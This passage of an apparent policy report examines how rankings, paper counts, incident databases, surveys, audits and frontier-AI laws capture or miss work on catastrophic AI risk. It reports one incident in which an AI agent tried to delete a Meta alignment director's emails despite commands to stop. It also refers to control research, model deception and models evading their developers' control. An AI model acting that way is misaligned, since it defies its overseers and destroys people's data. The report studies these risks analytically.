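Coverage of the Government AI Readiness Index provides a milder example. Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026) presented the country's Resilience score as its preparedness to manage AI risks, which is close to how Oxford Insights describes the domain. But readers could not tell from the score whether the Philippines had prepared for job losses, power shortages or an attack with a biological weapon.

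None of these examples involves a government that did less about catastrophic risk because it ranked well. This is only modest reassurance, because the pandemic index had the same weakness before 2020, when nobody had much reason to question the label "most prepared".

### What governments do with their ranks

Governments notice the rankings. Kazakhstan's AI ministry publicised the country's rise from 76th to 60th on the Government AI Readiness Index, according to The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness*. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) cites a report by Saudi Arabia's state news agency that the kingdom led its region. Jordan News' *Jordan Ranks Second Regionally and 49th Globally in the Responsible AI Index* reported that Jordan scored 40.46 in 2026, above the regional average of 32.07.

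Some of these announcements reported incorrect ranks. Oxford Insights published its ranking in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026 because it contained incorrect scores. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the country's rise to 49th. The correction moved the Philippines to 43rd, China from sixth to eighth, and Kazakhstan from 60th to 58th. The new edition was also designed around a different question and used new indicators, so changes in rank since the previous year partly reflect the new method. This makes China's rise from 23rd to eighth hard to interpret.

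The IMF advises using its index to find areas for improvement, not to rank countries, because many of the indicators are based on opinion surveys. NDTV still used it to rank countries, placing China 31st, India 72nd and Bangladesh 113th. The World Bank followed the advice more closely in a blog post that used the index to ask what other poor countries could learn from Rwanda, which scores higher than many much richer countries.

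Rankings may attract publicity, but there is little evidence that they cause governments to change policy. The makers of the indices hope that they do. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI*, a page from a programme that funds the index, says that the index's purpose includes encouraging governments to strengthen their commitments. Oxford Insights invites governments to send evidence of their work for the next edition of its index, which gives them a reason to do work they can report.

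Jamaica published a national AI strategy and rose from 122nd to 99th on the Government AI Readiness Index. Iida and colleagues say the strategy strengthened the country's readiness. Policy Capacity, the domain that covers such plans, supplies 5 of Jamaica's 40 points. Jamaica may have written the strategy for good reasons unrelated to the ranking, and a strategy can be useful. But for a small country that wanted to climb the ranking, a document would cost much less than a team of specialists who can test AI models.

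AGILE also gives marks for documents. A country gets 100 for having a national AI strategy, 100 if the strategy includes concrete plans, 100 if it covers training and 100 if it discusses ethics. All 40 countries now have a strategy, so the first mark no longer affects the ranking. A fifth mark, for whether the strategy deals with loss of control or severe misuse, would be just as easy to score and would probably separate the countries much better.

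Governments seem to have set up AI safety institutes in response to each other and to more capable models, rather than to the indices. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Zeng and colleagues counted nine countries, plus the European Union, with specialised AI safety institutions by February 2025, and noted that most worked within the international network that grew out of the summits. Oxford Insights and AGILE began giving credit for this network only after it existed.

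## Counts and surveys of AI safety work

Some national indices, such as AGILE, take part of their data from counts of research papers and AI incidents. Funders, officials and journalists also use such counts directly to judge how much people are doing about AI risk. In a simple count, a good result can't offset a bad one. But every item adds one to the total, whether it concerns biased loans or engineered viruses, so the total depends heavily on which items the counter includes.

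### How researchers count safety papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts AI safety articles worldwide. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended jobs in the real world with minimal side effects. The definition includes research on bias, explainability (showing why a system made a decision), robustness (working reliably in unfamiliar conditions or under attack) and alignment. Staff marked sample articles as safety research or not, and ETO used their judgements and keyword rules to train a program that sorts the rest.

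ETO calls this definition "broad by design", but it still leaves out some work on catastrophic risk. It excludes research agendas, most papers on public policy, and research on indirect effects, such as AI gradually destabilising governments.

According to ETO's *AI safety* page, organisations in the United States contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 56,000. An earlier update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and estimated that safety made up about 2 per cent of all AI research.

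Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords to count papers on "responsible AI" at six AI conferences. It found 1,521 in 2025, up 19 per cent from the year before. Security and safety was the largest topic with 641 papers, followed by fairness and bias (462), transparency and explainability (405), and privacy and data governance (248). Some papers count under more than one topic. The report gives no separate figure for catastrophic risk, and its definition of safety includes mental well-being, the environment and human rights.

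Responsible AI made up about 8 per cent of papers at the four general conferences, compared with ETO's 2 per cent. Stanford divides by the papers at a few leading conferences, while ETO divides by all the AI research in its collection, so the gap doesn't mean that Stanford's definition is four times as broad.

Counts also depend on the search method. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper at three of the six conferences Stanford covered, based on its title and abstract. It put fairness and general reliability in separate classes but still found 744 safety papers in 2025, more than Stanford found under "security and safety" at all six. Stanford's keyword search probably missed some papers, and Stanford may have put others under transparency and explainability.

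### One set of papers, four different shares

Applying several definitions to the same papers shows how the definition alone affects the count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides data for this comparison, covering 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva used language models to sort the papers into ethics, safety, reliability and general research, and then to give each ethics or safety paper one main topic. The table uses Silva's counts, but the grouping in the third row is this report's own, added for comparison.

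| What counts | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Safety only | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The four topics below, plus scalable oversight, monitoring, model organisms and agent foundations | 199 | 0.3% |
| Control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests, and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |

Control is the study of how to limit the damage from a model that works against its developers. Scalable oversight helps people supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Agent foundations is the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act.

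The broadest definition counts about one paper in 11, and the narrowest about one in 2,500. Silva treats the 28 papers as the field's research on catastrophic risk and notes that this is very few, given how often the field cites catastrophe to justify itself. The broad total overstates research on catastrophic risk, since most of the papers it includes are about subjects such as fair lending and privacy.

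Silva's count of 28 is too low. Each paper is counted under only one main topic, so a paper on detecting deception from a model's internals could fall under interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which has 761 papers. Silva also left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish much of their work on severe risks. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 101 papers on the same four topics out of 55,794, or 0.18 per cent. That is more than four times Silva's share, partly because this later count runs into 2026 and the topics are new.

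Nobody has a reliable way to identify the papers that reduce catastrophic risk. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were poor at it and that people sometimes contradicted each other.

A combined total can hide neglect of other subjects too. Ethics and safety together rose from 5.1 per cent of the papers in Silva's study in 2020 to 12.4 per cent in 2025, but safety accounted for about four-fifths of that rise. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva wrote the study to draw attention to this gap, which the combined figure doesn't show.

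A science ministry that relied on the 9.2 per cent figure might decide that severe risks already get plenty of attention. If it relied on the 0.04 per cent figure, it might fund research that already exists under another name.

### What companies publish and what they keep private

Broad counts can also give a strange picture of which companies work on safety. ETO's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes IBM, Amazon and Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Bosch's 93 articles may be excellent, and robustness matters a great deal in cars, but few people would look to Bosch for research on keeping control of very advanced AI.

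In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted only research that could make AI systems less likely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They found 80 such papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
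| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that developers do not trust | 0 |

For comparison, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 255 papers on "safety and reliability" among 1,272 company papers on generative AI, or 20 per cent. It covers a longer period, from January 2020 to March 2025, so the broader definition explains only part of the difference. Companies concentrated on testing and alignment and published little on what happens after a model's release.

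Even the narrow count includes a lot of work that companies have commercial reasons to do. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to produce output that embarrasses the company. Delaney and colleagues expected little growth in companies' incentives to study model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or systems that are safe by design. A research funder who saw only that a fifth of company papers concerned safety would have no reason to suspect gaps in these areas.

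The narrow count also misses work that companies don't publish. A company may keep a safety method secret because publishing it would help competitors build more capable models or show attackers what they have to get around. Some researchers don't bother to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues also excluded research on protecting models from theft. Their count understates how much safety work companies do, and a funder who relied on it alone might duplicate private research.

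### When a broad count is the right one

A broad count suits some decisions. A transport ministry that wants to know whether enough people study the reliability of self-driving cars should use something like ETO's definition, because a count limited to biological weapons and loss of control would not help it. ETO warns readers with longer-term concerns that its figures may cover different research from what they have in mind. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an early version of the count and explained that the researchers had chosen to look beyond existential risk.

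Narrow definitions of safety research can miss studies of how safety measures go wrong. Silva found several papers showing that filters for abusive language, and training meant to make models less offensive, harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These papers were presented as ethics research, so a narrow count would leave them out.

ETO could serve both kinds of reader by publishing its total with a breakdown by topic, as Silva did. The ministry and a funder concerned about pandemics could then each add up the topics they care about.

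### When a scam and a death each count as one

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. People submit reports, and editors decide whether AI was involved enough for a case to count. The database uses a set of rules that grows as new kinds of cases come up, rather than a fixed definition of an incident. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

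The editors give each incident a number, and each incident adds one to the total, however severe it is. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incident numbers that the database added from May to July 2026. Incident 1477 is a scam in which criminals used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for vet fees. Incident 1492 is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

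It is also hard to decide where one incident ends and another begins. A similar scam involving a different missing dog has its own incident number, but a network of fraudulent investment sites across 15,500 web domains has only one, as does Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that some patterns of events don't divide neatly into incidents and that uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm is unavoidable.

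The number of recorded incidents also depends on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and went back through older local coverage. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, but yearly totals reach the public with much less explanation. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incident reports rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Some of that rise could come from more reporting rather than more incidents.

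The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month, almost as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The OECD definition covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The harm can be indirect and of any size. The OECD studied how other fields define incidents before settling on its own definition, and its *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* called for one that was "precise yet adaptable".

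The AI Incident Database's total for 2025 was 362 incidents. If someone had used AI to start a pandemic that killed a million people that December, the total might have been 363.

### Sorting incidents by severity

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is working on this problem with its AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the database's incidents in five ways. The team's online charts let people sort incidents by how much harm they caused or by their effect on national security. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to see whether the models could classify incidents as consistently as people do.

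Severity ratings would distinguish the puppy incident from the school incident. But the tracker rates only harm that has already happened, so it can't include a future catastrophe.

A long period without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is $p$ each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the risk of a catastrophe were 10 per cent each year, the chance of ten years without one would still be 35 per cent. Even at an annual risk of 26 per cent, it would be about one in twenty. This calculation also assumes a constant risk, but AI systems become more capable every year, so the early years are even weaker evidence about the later ones.

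Incident counts are an even worse guide to how much work companies do on catastrophic risk. A company that stops someone from getting help with a dangerous virus adds no incidents to the count, and neither does a company that takes no precautions and gets lucky.

Some incidents could still be early warnings, as small leaks at an oil refinery may be. In incident 1542, an AI agent tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop, which is a small example of loss of control. Atherton's group for AI agents and cybersecurity contains 11 of the 148 incidents, and a yearly total of all incidents doesn't show whether that group is growing.

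The main danger is that a regulator might divide its staff according to these numbers. A regulator with 100 inspectors that used Atherton's categories would assign 18 to scams and impersonation, 13 to false citations and similar errors in formal records, 7 to AI agents and cybersecurity, and none to engineered pandemics. That division might suit a consumer protection agency, but it would serve a national security agency very poorly.

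These problems matter less for other uses of incident databases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several, including preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks, checking whether precautions work and helping insurers estimate risk. Someone trying to prevent the next voice-cloning scam needs good descriptions of earlier ones far more than an exact total.

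### What companies could tick in surveys

In surveys, companies report what they do about risk, but their answers depend on the options they are given. For their 2025 responsible AI survey, Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey gave business leaders a list of 15 risks and asked which ones they considered relevant and which they were actively working to reduce. This table shows the options closest to catastrophic risk.

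| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44% | 29% |
| National security | 12% | 6% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% |
| Political stability | 4% | 3% |

The other ten were inaccuracy, regulatory compliance, privacy, intellectual property infringement, reputation, explainability, fairness, misuse of resources, job losses and the environment. None of the 15 is specific to catastrophic risk. A manager who ticks "unintended system actions" may be worried about a customer service agent that gives too many refunds, and one who ticks "cybersecurity" may mean phishing emails.

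McKinsey's own survey also doesn't list weapons of mass destruction or loss of control by name. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Its list also has 15 risks, but it splits cybersecurity into attacks that trick people and attacks that exploit technical flaws, drops misuse of resources, and changes the wording to "unauthorized or unintended action".

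Tinkoff and colleagues report that the companies that make the most money from AI are working to reduce more AI risks than other companies are. This may be true, but a company that ticks reputation, explainability and intellectual property would count as managing three risks, while one that put all its effort into preventing a major cyberattack would count as managing one.

The options suit the people McKinsey surveyed. Only about 200 of them worked in technology, and an insurer or a clothing shop can do very little about whether a model helps someone build a weapon. A long list of remote dangers would also have annoyed respondents. The results help show how ordinary businesses handle AI.

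These survey results are a poor guide to work on catastrophic risk. Counting mitigation of "cybersecurity" or "unintended actions" as preparation for a catastrophe overstates the amount of such work. But a company that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge has no suitable answer to choose, so its work may not be recorded. Businesses were not asked about catastrophe, so the 7 per cent for physical safety is not evidence that they considered it and dismissed it.

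Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations without any responsible AI policy fell from 24 to 11 per cent. A company with a policy only on copyright and customer data counts as having one, so the fall doesn't show that more companies are addressing catastrophic risk. Reading it that way would matter most to lawmakers deciding whether companies can manage AI risk voluntarily.

### Counting people and money

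Estimates of staff and spending also combine different subjects. In the 2025 survey, 41 per cent of organisations with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, including 22 per cent that had budgeted $50 million or more. This spending could cover specialist staff, technical systems or legal services. Sixty per cent of organisations said the European Union's privacy law influenced their practices, more than named any other rule. Much of the spending may therefore be on privacy, and the total overstates work on catastrophic risk by an unknown but probably large amount.

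Staffing figures can mislead even before anyone splits them by subject. The chapter's highlights in the Stanford HAI report say that AI governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025. According to the chapter itself, 17 per cent is the share of organisations that gave people in such roles the main responsibility for AI governance, up from 14 per cent. That figure does not show how many people held these roles or whether any of them worked on severe risks.

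Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives a narrower estimate for five large AI companies. It estimates that safety teams make up under 5 per cent of staff at one company, under 3 per cent at two, under 2 per cent at one and under 1 per cent at one. Arb Research used only public information and warns that its figures could be well off. The estimate also leaves out people on other teams, such as security engineers who protect models from theft, so it may understate the number of people whose work reduces catastrophic risk.

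Counting every related job can instead hide cuts to the safety team. Suppose a company has 80 people in safety, 200 in security and 120 in privacy and law, for a total of 400. The next year it halves the safety team and hires 60 more security staff. Its "responsible AI" total rises to 420, and a board member who sees only that total will think all of this work has grown. Whether the change makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on what the 40 lost researchers were doing and what the 60 new security staff protect.

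Research funding is no easier to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 120 papers that credited the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, 10 that credited the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 that credited the Future of Life Institute. These are counts of acknowledgements, so a travel grant can count as much as a million-dollar grant. They also miss grants that led to reports, training or policy work instead of conference papers. A donor looking for neglected subjects could not use these counts to learn how much money goes to preventing a catastrophe.

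## Audits, certificates and disclosure laws

Surveys and staff counts mostly rely on what companies report about themselves. In an audit, an outsider checks the company. Disclosure laws require companies to publish certain information and penalize false statements. People reasonably trust audits and legally required disclosures more than survey answers, but a clean audit may cover only one risk, or only the company's paperwork.

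### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023 New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it as

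$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of a problem, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. For tools that score applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

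The city's rule includes an invented example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The table shows four groups from that example. The first two are compared with each other, and each of the last two is compared with the best of 14 combinations of sex and race.

| Group | Applicants | Share above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
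| Hispanic or Latino men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

Someone who saw only the figures for men and women would think the tool satisfied the four-fifths rule. The figure for Asian women is far worse, though with 12 applicants some of the gap could be chance. Combining people into larger groups can hide a problem even in an audit that measures only bias, which is why the city requires separate ratios.

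No audit result counts as a pass or a fail. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no particular action whatever the auditor finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that early news coverage nevertheless described the law as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias.

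They analysed 116 of these audits and found that missing data on applicants' race and sex could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose another 20 women left their sex blank and none of them was selected. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. New York State's comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

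Bias audits cover race and sex in hiring. Few people would expect them to cover anything else, so although these audits have many faults, they don't hide work on catastrophic risk.

### A certificate for how a company is managed

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to misread, because it covers AI in general. Two international standards bodies published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. An outside certifier then checks that the system meets the standard and that staff follow the system.

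The certifier assesses a company's procedures, not whether a particular model is safe. Suppose two companies are equally thorough in assessing whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. One cancels a release if the model gives a novice any useful help, while the other will release a model that gives a good deal of help. Both could earn the certificate. The certificate also covers procedures for fairness, privacy and security together, so a customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell how the company handles any one of them.

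Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received the certificate, which it described as independent confirmation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks from its AI systems. That is a fair description of a management system, but the announcement's headline called the certificate a certification for "responsible AI". A customer who read only the headline could think it was a finding about how Anthropic's models behave.

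### When one failure makes the whole result negative

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks many obligations, from labelling advertisements to protecting children. Two of the most important are assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as those to public health, elections and fundamental rights. These audits are not about AI catastrophes, but they test what happens when a law doesn't let good results on one obligation make up for failure on another.

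Under the European Commission's rules for these audits, the auditor's conclusion on each obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The overall opinion matches the worst of these conclusions (worst-case aggregation), so a single negative conclusion makes it negative. A platform therefore can't make up for a failure to assess risks by labelling its advertisements perfectly.

In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. KPMG (2026) found that only 6 per cent of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11 per cent a year earlier, but this large improvement hardly changed the overall results.

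This is what the rule would lead one to expect. If an auditor examines 40 obligations, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of avoiding a negative overall opinion is

$$0.94^{40} \approx 0.08$$

or about one in twelve. The overall opinion also gives no clue to which obligation a platform failed. In the first round, auditors reached at least one negative conclusion about every platform except Wikipedia. But Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only X, formerly Twitter, received any negative conclusions on assessing and reducing systemic risks. The others had failed on something else.

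Their better results on systemic risk are not very reassuring either. Under the Commission's rules, auditors must judge whether a platform's precautions are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Albert found that most auditors instead checked whether the platform had documented a process. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this, without judging whether a particular launch should have had an assessment. Auditors had few standards to go by, and under the rules they must base their criteria partly on benchmarks that the platform supplies.

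An auditor can also decline to reach a conclusion, which does not count as a negative one. In the first round, auditors withheld conclusions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. An industry group had advised auditors to do this, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence the auditors had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them.

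X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice and criticised how X assessed risks from its recommendation system, advertising and use of data. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. The next year it hired a different auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on the obligations under investigation. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but even a rule against offsetting has little effect if a company can replace an auditor who finds failures with one who reaches no conclusion.

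### A separate chapter for severe AI risks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, treats severe risks separately. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and lists the four systemic risks that EuroSafeAI's dashboard grades: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must decide whether each of these risks is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable, so strong protection against cyberattacks can't make up for weak protection against biological weapons.

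Companies can sign the Code's chapters separately. When the first list of signatories came out in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign. If companies had been able to sign only the whole Code, xAI would have had to accept copyright rules it objected to or reject the safety rules as well. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

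A signature is weak evidence of the quality of a company's work. Mistral signed the whole Code, but a year later the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from it, and xAI got an F for existential safety. Neither fact proves a breach, because companies report to the EU's AI Office and don't always have to publish what they send. Companies also have much freedom in how they test for these risks. Emmerson and colleagues note that the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence.

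### More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage

Three American states have also passed laws that deal with severe AI risks separately. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three cover developers of models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publishing policies on fairness or privacy doesn't meet that duty.

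The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way. California's text, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, refers to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate first passed, adds that the harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

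- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

All three laws exclude harm from information already public in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

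A threshold of 50 people is far below Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, which is about a tenth of the world's population, or 16 million times as many people. Under these laws, a theft of $1.1 billion and a pandemic that kills millions both count as catastrophic risks. Someone who added up a company's work on "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it could still mistake a lot of work against theft for work against pandemics.

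The definition also leaves out some very large harms. If criminals used a model to help plan an attack on hospital computers that killed 60 people, the Illinois text might not cover it, because people directed the attack. The text also requires a single incident, which excludes harms that build up through many small ones. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a measure of cyber risk that would count them. For one type of attack, the extra harm from AI in a year is

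$$\text{extra harm} = N_1P_1h_1 - N_0P_0h_0$$

where $N$ is the number of attempted attacks, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average harm from a success, with AI (1) and without it (0). Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year, 1 per cent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The yearly harm is $2 billion. If AI raises the number of attempts to 120,000 and the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the harm rises to $3.6 billion. That is an extra $1.6 billion a year, although no single attack comes anywhere near the legal threshold.

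*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compares how fully companies' own policies, the California and New York laws, and the EU Code cover four broad kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Company policies | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended behaviour, including loss of control | Partly | Partly | Fully |
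| Information security | Fully | Fully | Fully |
| Social effects, such as emotional dependence on chatbots | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The state laws are narrow partly to keep companies from filling their frameworks with easier subjects. But these frameworks don't cover all serious harm from AI, and a lawmaker could wrongly assume that they do.

### Auditing companies against their own promises

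Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Under the senate's version of the bill, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

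A favourable audit would mean that the company has a framework of the required kind and follows it, but not that the framework is strict enough, because the company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anterola and colleagues found that these thresholds differ widely between companies. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much extra harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's two depend on what a model can do. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company continued to test for them.

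Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that auditors could check at every company. They worked out an illustrative version for cyberattacks, using their own assumptions for many of the numbers, but found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons. Biological weapons, the risk that could kill the most people, may therefore be the hardest to audit against a shared standard.

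A company can also weaken its framework and then pass an audit against the weaker version. The Illinois bill allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. California's requirement to have a framework did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. The requirement may have made the change easier for outsiders to notice, though.

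"Substantially complied" is also a single verdict on many duties, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and responding to incidents. The description of deviations should prevent that verdict from hiding a serious failure, unless the company redacts it. The Illinois bill lacks the EU's rule that one failure makes the whole result negative, and it does not stop a company from replacing an auditor that criticizes it, as X did. How much either omission matters will be unclear until the first audits appear.

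### Stating how much an auditor could check

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding audit that covers a whole company instead of one model. They warn that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A company might control its public chatbot well while its staff use a more dangerous model that the auditor never sees, or while its model weights are easy to steal. Auditors also tend to examine what is easiest to see rather than what matters most for risk.

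They want every audit to state one of four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence the auditor has in the conclusions.

| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some private documents | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Hidden systems, and any deliberate concealment |
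| 2 | Months of testing, internal records and staff interviews | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules for this release | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3 | Several years of monitoring with full access to models | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous checks, including of computer hardware | The company kept to limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

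Level 1 audits are possible now. Brundage and colleagues count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the earliest examples. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, and think the top two levels need further research. They very roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit about $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year.

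These levels would show how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion, but they would be easy to mistake for safety grades. In a level 3 audit, the auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are terrible. In a level 1 audit, the auditor could find no problems because they had only three weeks to look. A company that advertised its "level 3 audit" without the conclusion would invite the same misunderstanding as one that advertises a management certificate.

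The example conclusions in the table avoid many of the problems of a composite score because each specifies a particular danger or rule and what the auditor checked. Audit reports would also have to list which risks the auditor covered, which they left out and why, so a reader could see if nobody had looked at biological weapons. But Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an auditor might agree with a company that the risk from its models is "currently low". Their category of deliberate misuse alone runs from fraud to nuclear weapons, so such a broad conclusion could hide a lot about individual risks.

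## Reasons for measuring the risks together

The EU code and the American state laws treat severe AI risks separately from fairness and privacy. Many researchers dislike that separation, and some of their reasons are good. Some objections are to studying the risks separately, with different people investigating catastrophic risk and everyday harms and rarely comparing results. Others are to scoring them separately, with catastrophic risk given its own grade. One team could study all the risks together and still publish a grade for each.

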